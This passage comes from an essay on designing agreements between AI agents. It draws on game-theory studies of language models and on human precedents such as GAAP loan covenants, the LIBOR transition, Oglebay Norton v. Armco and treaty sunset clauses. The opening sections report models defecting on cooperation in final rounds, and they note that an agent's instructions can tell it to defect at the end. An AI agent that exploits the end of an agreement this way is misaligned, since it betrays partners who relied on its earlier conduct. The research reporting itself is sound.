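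The figures for the leading models are rough, because Affonso ran only one trial of each combination and used opponents that followed fixed rules. Some of Claude's drop from nearly 100% in the first round may have been retaliation, since it rarely cooperated with an opponent that had just defected. But the contrast with Gemini is large, so a partner's good conduct for nine months may be weak evidence of how it will behave in the tenth.

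An update can also change how an agent treats the end of an agreement. In Affonso's cooperation games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several versions. A company's partner may therefore behave differently at the end of an agreement than it did at signing, even if both agents still read every term the same way.

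Other models usually don't react to the last round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models in a game where players contribute tokens to a common pot. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more out of 20 when the end was uncertain. But when told it was playing the final round, it gave its usual amount in all but one setting. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that in a similar game, most models contributed about as much as people at the start, but none did at the end.

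A few results complicate the case for a random ending:

- In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had lower penalties in a prisoner's dilemma when they knew the number of rounds.
- In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through all 15 rounds of a game whose length they didn't know. This shows that a hidden end can go with steady cooperation, but no group knew the length, so the cause is unclear.
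- *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) records a case in which Gemini misread the rule. It took a 75% chance of ending after each round to mean an average of four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33, and gave the longer future as a reason to cooperate.

Parties who choose a random end should therefore state the expected length as well as the daily probability. Instructions may also help. When Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, reminded a small reasoning model that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score, it waited until later in ten-round matches to defect. But the company that writes an agent's instructions can just as easily tell it to defect in the last round.

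Agreements among several agents need some slack at the end. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players tried to build up a shared fund of 120 units over ten rounds. If each pays two units a round, they reach the target exactly, so one player who pays nothing in the last round leaves the group short. This often happened in groups that mixed models, while groups that had overpaid earlier could still reach the target. A joint project could collect the money it needs before the final payment is due.

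For two parties, a deposit is probably more dependable than a random end date. If A could save $300 by skipping checks on its final batch, the risk of forfeiting a $500 deposit removes the motive, provided B is likely to catch it. This works even if A's agent understands backward induction. But someone still has to decide whether A skipped the checks, so the agreement's interpreter must stay available until the deposit is settled.

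### Duties that outlast the agreement

Some duties must continue after the agreement ends. B may have promised to keep A's prices secret, delete the records and restrict any record that identifies someone. Lawyers list such duties in a survival clause. These duties are particularly exposed to the end-game problem, because B must perform them when it no longer expects anything from A.

The companies can shorten the list by completing some duties, but not secrecy, before the agreement expires. For example, B could delete its copies before the last day and recover its deposit once A has checked the deletion log. But if the 400 records are still in dispute, deletion would destroy the evidence, so a neutral custodian should keep a copy until the companies settle the claim.

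Concepts can also change after the agreement expires, when the parties can no longer revise its terms at renewal. Suppose B promised to delete "all copies" of the records and had trained a model on them. Years later, both companies may recognise that the model can reproduce some of the records, and argue over whether it counts as a copy. A list of the files and models that B must delete would avoid much of this argument. The clause also needs an interpreter that will remain available for as long as the duties last, which rules out most commercial model versions.

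Duties that survive the agreement may need their own end dates. A price list might lose its value after two years, but there is no set date after which a patient's identity becomes harmless to reveal. For personal data, the companies could agree that the stricter reading applies after expiry until B deletes the records, which it can do if it finds the duty too burdensome.

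## Human contracts whose defined terms changed

Banks, shipping companies and governments have also signed agreements whose terms later changed meaning or stopped referring to anything. Some froze the old meaning, some renegotiated and some set an end date. Public records show how often they made each choice and some of the costs.

### Loans tied to accounting rules

A bank that lends to a company wants an early warning if the company gets into trouble. The loan agreement therefore contains covenants, which are promises about the company's finances, such as keeping its debt below four times its yearly earnings. A company that breaks a covenant usually has to ask its lenders for a waiver, and they may demand more control in return. In the US, covenants generally take the meaning of "debt" and "earnings" from generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which keep changing. Zhu (2020),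 in *The Treatment of Accounting Changes in Covenants and Debt Contracting Efficiency*, counts an average of 16.7 changes to GAAP a year from 2009 to 2018.

One of these changes put operating leases, such as ordinary shop rentals, on the balance sheet. A retailer could then exceed its agreed debt limit without signing a new lease. Similarly, ARTISTdirect, a US company, broke its covenants at the end of 2005 because accounting rules classed a liability from its financing as current. In April 2006 its lenders waived the breach and amended the loans so that this liability would no longer count.

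Lenders and borrowers deal with rule changes in three ways. The shares below come from Zhu's sample of 5,605 loans of at least five years to 1,716 US companies.

| Clause | Rules that apply | Share of loans | Nearest mechanism for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Those in force at signing | 26% | Pinned snapshot |
| Rolling ("floating" in Zhu) | Those in force at the time | 10% | A named model "or any successor" |
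| Frozen on request | New rules, unless either side asks to keep the old ones | 64% | Re-ratification trigger, with the old reading as fallback |

In some frozen-on-request contracts, the freeze lasts until whoever asked for it withdraws the request or the parties amend the loan. In others, both sides must negotiate in good faith after a request, and the old rules apply in the meantime.

Earlier research suggested that freezing was becoming more common. Christensen and Nikolaev (2017), in *Contracting on GAAP Changes*, classified 16,655 credit agreements of listed US companies, coding a sample by hand and the rest with an automated search. Between 1994 and 2012, a growing share of agreements excluded changes to accounting rules. Companies with more uncertain prospects were more likely to include these changes, but they also moved away from including them faster.

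Christensen and Nikolaev link the trend partly to the bodies that write the rules, which had begun to put relevance first and to bring US rules closer to international ones. Zhu gives goodwill as an example of why a lender might object. Goodwill is the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. Companies used to write it down gradually, but under newer rules they test whether it has lost value, and managers can influence the test.

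Most of these studies counted clauses as frozen even if they froze a rule only on request. Zhu counted these clauses separately in a larger set of 18,923 contracts and found that their share rose from 7.4% in 1996 to 66.5% in 2017. So the option to freeze a rule is mainly what spread, and new rules now apply by default under most contracts.

Lenders seem to have driven the use of frozen-on-request clauses. Where Bank of America was a lead lender, 74% of loans had them. Borrowers tend to prefer rolling clauses because a freeze forces them to keep a second set of accounts, and larger and safer borrowers got rolling clauses more often. Frozen-on-request clauses were also more common after a year with many rule changes, which suggests that parties accept the burden of a flexible clause when they expect to need the flexibility.

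To judge whether the clauses work, Zhu looked for false alarms, where a healthy company breaks a covenant, and missed warnings, where a company in trouble doesn't. In the main test for false alarms, Zhu checked whether companies whose shares had done unusually well for two quarters still reported a breach. They did in 163 of 10,503 cases. For missed warnings, Zhu counted the months between a share-price crash of more than 28% relative to the market and the first breach. Frozen-on-request loans did better on both measures, especially after accounting changes that affected covenants. The published version, *Treatment of Accounting Changes and Covenant Violation Errors* (Zhu, 2024), reports the same pattern.

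This is decent evidence, but share prices are a rough guide to whether a company can repay its debts, and the parties chose their own clauses. Zhu corrects for that choice statistically, which works only if the correction accounts for the right differences between companies. The reduction in false alarms also disappeared during the financial crisis and when borrower and lender wanted different rules. The second condition applies to A and B, who want different readings of "anonymised".

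Freezing a loan contract's accounting terms can require the borrower to keep a second set of accounts, and Zhu cites research showing that borrowers accept higher interest rates to avoid this. Renegotiation fees can reach 1% of the money committed, or $500,000 on a $50 million loan. If several banks lend together, an amendment typically needs the consent of lenders holding at least half the loan, and a material change needs the consent of all of them.

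The parties can avoid some of this by freezing a single term. A 2016 loan from JPMorgan Chase to AT&T classified leases under the rules in force on the signing date, because both sides knew new lease rules were coming. Li, Sun and Tseng (2023), in *Lenders' Liability Recognition Preference*, found that lenders often didn't want the broader category. Of 7,058 debt contracts filed from 2014 to 2020, 71% mentioned leases that companies kept off the balance sheet, but only 27% counted the long-term ones as liabilities. A and B could likewise freeze the meaning of "anonymised" for payment and let less sensitive terms change with their updates.

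### The end of LIBOR

A borrower can still apply an old accounting rule after it changes, but LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, ceased to exist as a usable rate. It was supposed to measure the interest rate banks paid to borrow from each other without collateral. A loan might charge LIBOR plus 2%. After the 2008 financial crisis, investigators uncovered attempts to manipulate LIBOR. Banks also had to estimate much of the rate because few real transactions supported it.

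In 2014 the US authorities set up the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC) to find a replacement for dollar LIBOR. In its closing report, ARRC (2023) recalls that reformers first tried to save the rate, partly by clarifying that it covered banks' wholesale borrowing in a range of financial centres, not only the London interbank market. This changed the definition of LIBOR in contracts that still used the same word.

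In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, the head of the UK regulator, warned that he couldn't guarantee LIBOR after 2021, but the market kept using it. According to ABA Banking Journal (2021), the value of contracts and securities tied to dollar LIBOR grew from $199 trillion in 2016 to $223 trillion in early 2021. About $90 trillion of that would still be outstanding after June 2023, when the last dollar rates were due to end.

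Most of the contracts had a fallback clause, but the drafters had planned for a rate that went missing for a few days. ARRC's review of typical clauses found the following:

| Contract | First fallback | If that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | Ask banks for quotes | Nothing specified |
| Business loans | Often, ask banks for quotes | The prime rate or similar, usually well above LIBOR |
| Floating-rate notes | Ask banks for quotes | The last published LIBOR, fixed from then on |
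| Adjustable-rate mortgages | The noteholder names a new rate | No rule for adjusting the margin |

Asking banks for quotes was a poor fallback because they were unlikely to provide them, for much the same reasons they wanted to stop supplying LIBOR. A and B would make the same mistake if their fallback for a model were another model from the same provider, which could retire both. Some of the later fallbacks would also have moved money from one side to the other, for example by suddenly making a business borrower pay much more interest.

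The derivatives industry repaired its contracts with one document. ISDA (2020), the industry's trade association, published a protocol that any company could join by signing a standard letter. The letter added the new fallbacks to every covered contract between that company and every other signatory. Nobody could attach conditions, and a company that later withdrew couldn't undo amendments already agreed. By February 2026, ISDA listed 16,355 parties, which form about 134 million possible pairs. Most of those pairs have never traded with each other, but signing one letter per company still avoided many separate negotiations.

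In a July 2020 letter, ISDA (2020) worried that each company might wait to see who else signed the protocol, so it let companies commit in escrow before the launch. The amendments took effect on 25 January 2021, four and a half years after regulators first asked ISDA for better fallbacks. O'Malia (2021), in *Countdown to New Fallbacks*, counted more than 5,900 entities eleven days before that date. Linklaters' *ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol becomes effective* put the number of parties at over 12,000 on the day the amendments took effect.

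The protocol couldn't fix bonds, which may have thousands of owners. ARRC found that changing the fallback in a floating-rate note or a securitisation (a bond backed by a pool of loans) under US law generally required every owner to agree. One owner who was hard to find, or who profited from the old clause, could block the change. The Association of Corporate Treasurers cites ARRC's estimate that $1.9 trillion of bonds and securitisations would still depend on dollar LIBOR after June 2023, many with no effective way to switch.

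Congress therefore changed the contracts by law in March 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR)* chapter, contracts with no workable fallback moved to a rate that the Federal Reserve selected, based on SOFR plus a fixed margin. SOFR measures the cost of overnight borrowing against collateral. The U.S. Code's *LIBOR contracts* section cancelled clauses that relied on polling banks, but left alone most contracts that named a clear replacement unrelated to LIBOR. Neither side could treat the new rate as a breach or use it as a reason to leave the contract.

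The margin kept the new rate roughly in line with the old one. For three-month LIBOR, it was 0.26161 percentage points, or $2,616 a year on a $1 million loan. A and B couldn't do this with a model's verdicts, because adding a constant can't make a new model accept the same 400 records as an old one.

When LIBOR ended, contracts that relied on it lost their outside interpreter and were renegotiated on an enormous scale. ARRC says the switch avoided serious disruption but took billions of dollars and millions of hours of work. ARRC had at first offered lenders a choice between a fallback clause under which the parties would agree on a replacement later and a "hardwired" clause that named one in advance. In 2020 it dropped the first because it was harder to carry out.

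ARRC now recommends an ordered list of replacements for SOFR in contracts based on it. The first is a replacement that the Federal Reserve recommends, the second is another overnight rate, and the last is the Federal Reserve's policy target. A and B could similarly list their snapshot first, then an open-weight model from a different developer, and then a human arbitrator.

### A price list that stopped

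The fallback clause in a much smaller contract failed in a simpler way. In 1957 Oglebay Norton agreed to ship iron ore across the Great Lakes for the steelmaker Armco. The price was the regular rate for the season "as recognized by the leading iron ore shippers". If there was no such rate, the companies would agree on one. According to StudyBuddy Pro's case summary, the companies took the rate from a trade journal, *Skillings Mining Review*, until 1983. Quimbee adds that they had extended the contract to 2010 by the time shipping rates stopped being public, between 1983 and 1985.

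Oglebay Norton and Armco couldn't agree on a shipping rate for 1986, and Oglebay went to court. In *Oglebay Norton Co. v. Armco, Inc* (1990), the Ohio Supreme Court had to decide whether the contract still bound the companies and whether a court could set the rate at $6.25 a ton. It held that the companies had meant to be bound. According to Casebriefs, it also held that the trial court could set a rate and require the companies to negotiate, with a mediator, before each shipping season.

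The contract in this case relied on a fixed outside reference, with renegotiation as the fallback. Renegotiation failed as soon as the companies wanted different prices, and the final ruling came four years after the season in dispute. Ohio's law on the sale of goods has a better default. *Open price term* (2006), a section of the Ohio Revised Code, sets a reasonable price if the parties meant to make a deal but the outside standard they agreed on is no longer available.

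Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* opens with Oglebay as an example of judges supplying a missing term. A model can often infer what kind of price the parties wanted, but one pinned in 1957 would have struggled with this case because it would have had no data on freight rates in 1986. For terms that depend on a market, the interpreter needs current data even if the meaning of the term stays fixed.

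### Treaties with an end date

Governments often have no court that can force the other side to keep an agreement, so they rely more on how they write it. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied these drafting choices in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), using a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security.

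Koremenos argues that states limit a treaty's duration when they are unsure how its benefits will be divided. A permanent treaty might lock a state into a bad deal. A treaty that ends after a set period lets states see how it works and then adjust it, but each renegotiation takes time and effort. States should therefore limit a treaty's duration only when there is enough uncertainty to justify that effort. Consistent with this argument, limited durations were more common in her data where such uncertainty was present.

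In earlier work she applied the idea to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Italy, West Germany and other countries objected because they would be giving up nuclear weapons without knowing how the treaty would affect their security or their civil nuclear industries. The compromise was a first term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend the treaty permanently or for further fixed periods. In 1995 they made it permanent.

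The end date forced a vote, which the states without nuclear weapons used to obtain stronger regular reviews, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Once the treaty was permanent, they could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the nuclear powers disarmed too slowly.

This is evidence for combining sunset clauses with renegotiation, but on a different problem from A and B's. Koremenos's argument concerns uncertainty about who will gain from a treaty, not about what its words refer to, so it provides little evidence about whether a new term would reveal a change in how B reads "anonymised".

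### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

The main difference between these contracts and agreements between AI agents is how much the parties learn about a change before it happens. Accounting rules change more often than most companies replace their models, but each change comes as a published text that states what it alters, and the new lease rules were public for years before they took effect. LIBOR's users had almost six years between Bailey's warning and the end of the dollar rates. Model providers give far less notice, and none supplies a list of the cases that its next model will classify differently. The human contracts therefore mainly show what people do once they know a term has changed, whereas A and B first have to find out that it has.

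In the human cases, the change also usually came from outside the deal. A borrower doesn't write accounting rules or decide when they change. B's owner, however, can choose when to update B, which creates a risk of hold-up. Frozen-on-request clauses succeeded in contracts where neither side controlled when the terms changed, which weakens the evidence that they would work for AI agents.

These clauses also rely on one public rulebook that changes for borrower and lender together. A and B have no such common standard, so if their contract said that new readings apply unless somebody objects, it would be unclear whose new reading it meant. They could adopt a definition of "anonymised" that an industry body maintains and revises, and then a frozen-on-request clause would work much as it does in a loan.

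Agents can negotiate faster than people. A company can run 500 copies of its agent and reopen 500 contracts in an afternoon, whereas the LIBOR transition occupied 12 ARRC working groups with members from over 400 organisations. This speed makes renegotiation more attractive than it has been for humans when both sides gain from a change. It helps less when one side gains by refusing. A bondholder with a veto can still refuse a fast negotiator, and lack of time was not why Oglebay and Armco failed to agree. Fast negotiation also makes it easier to ask for concessions, so companies may need the fee for reopening a term even more than lenders do.

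Human contracts can rely on institutions that small agreements between agents can't. Congress rewrote LIBOR contracts because over $200 trillion depended on the rate. An Ohio court could spend years on a shipping price because the contract had decades left to run. Neither remedy makes sense for $800 worth of records, so A and B need to write an arbitrator or a deposit into the deal. Small agreements would be easier to repair if many used identical wording, since companies could adopt a new definition by signing one letter, as they did with ISDA's protocol. But a flawed definition shared by thousands of agents would fail in all their agreements at once, as LIBOR's fallbacks nearly did.

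The most serious difference concerns frozen terms. An accountant with a copy of the 2016 lease rules can apply them today and point to the paragraph that settles a dispute. An old model gives verdicts only while somebody can run it, and no written rule explains them. If A and B keep it running, freezing may be less work for them than for a borrower, because they need the old model only for disputed records, while the borrower needs a second set of accounts every quarter. At signing, they should still write down the reasons for the old model's verdicts on a few dozen typical records, so that a person could apply the old reading from those reasons if the model becomes unavailable.
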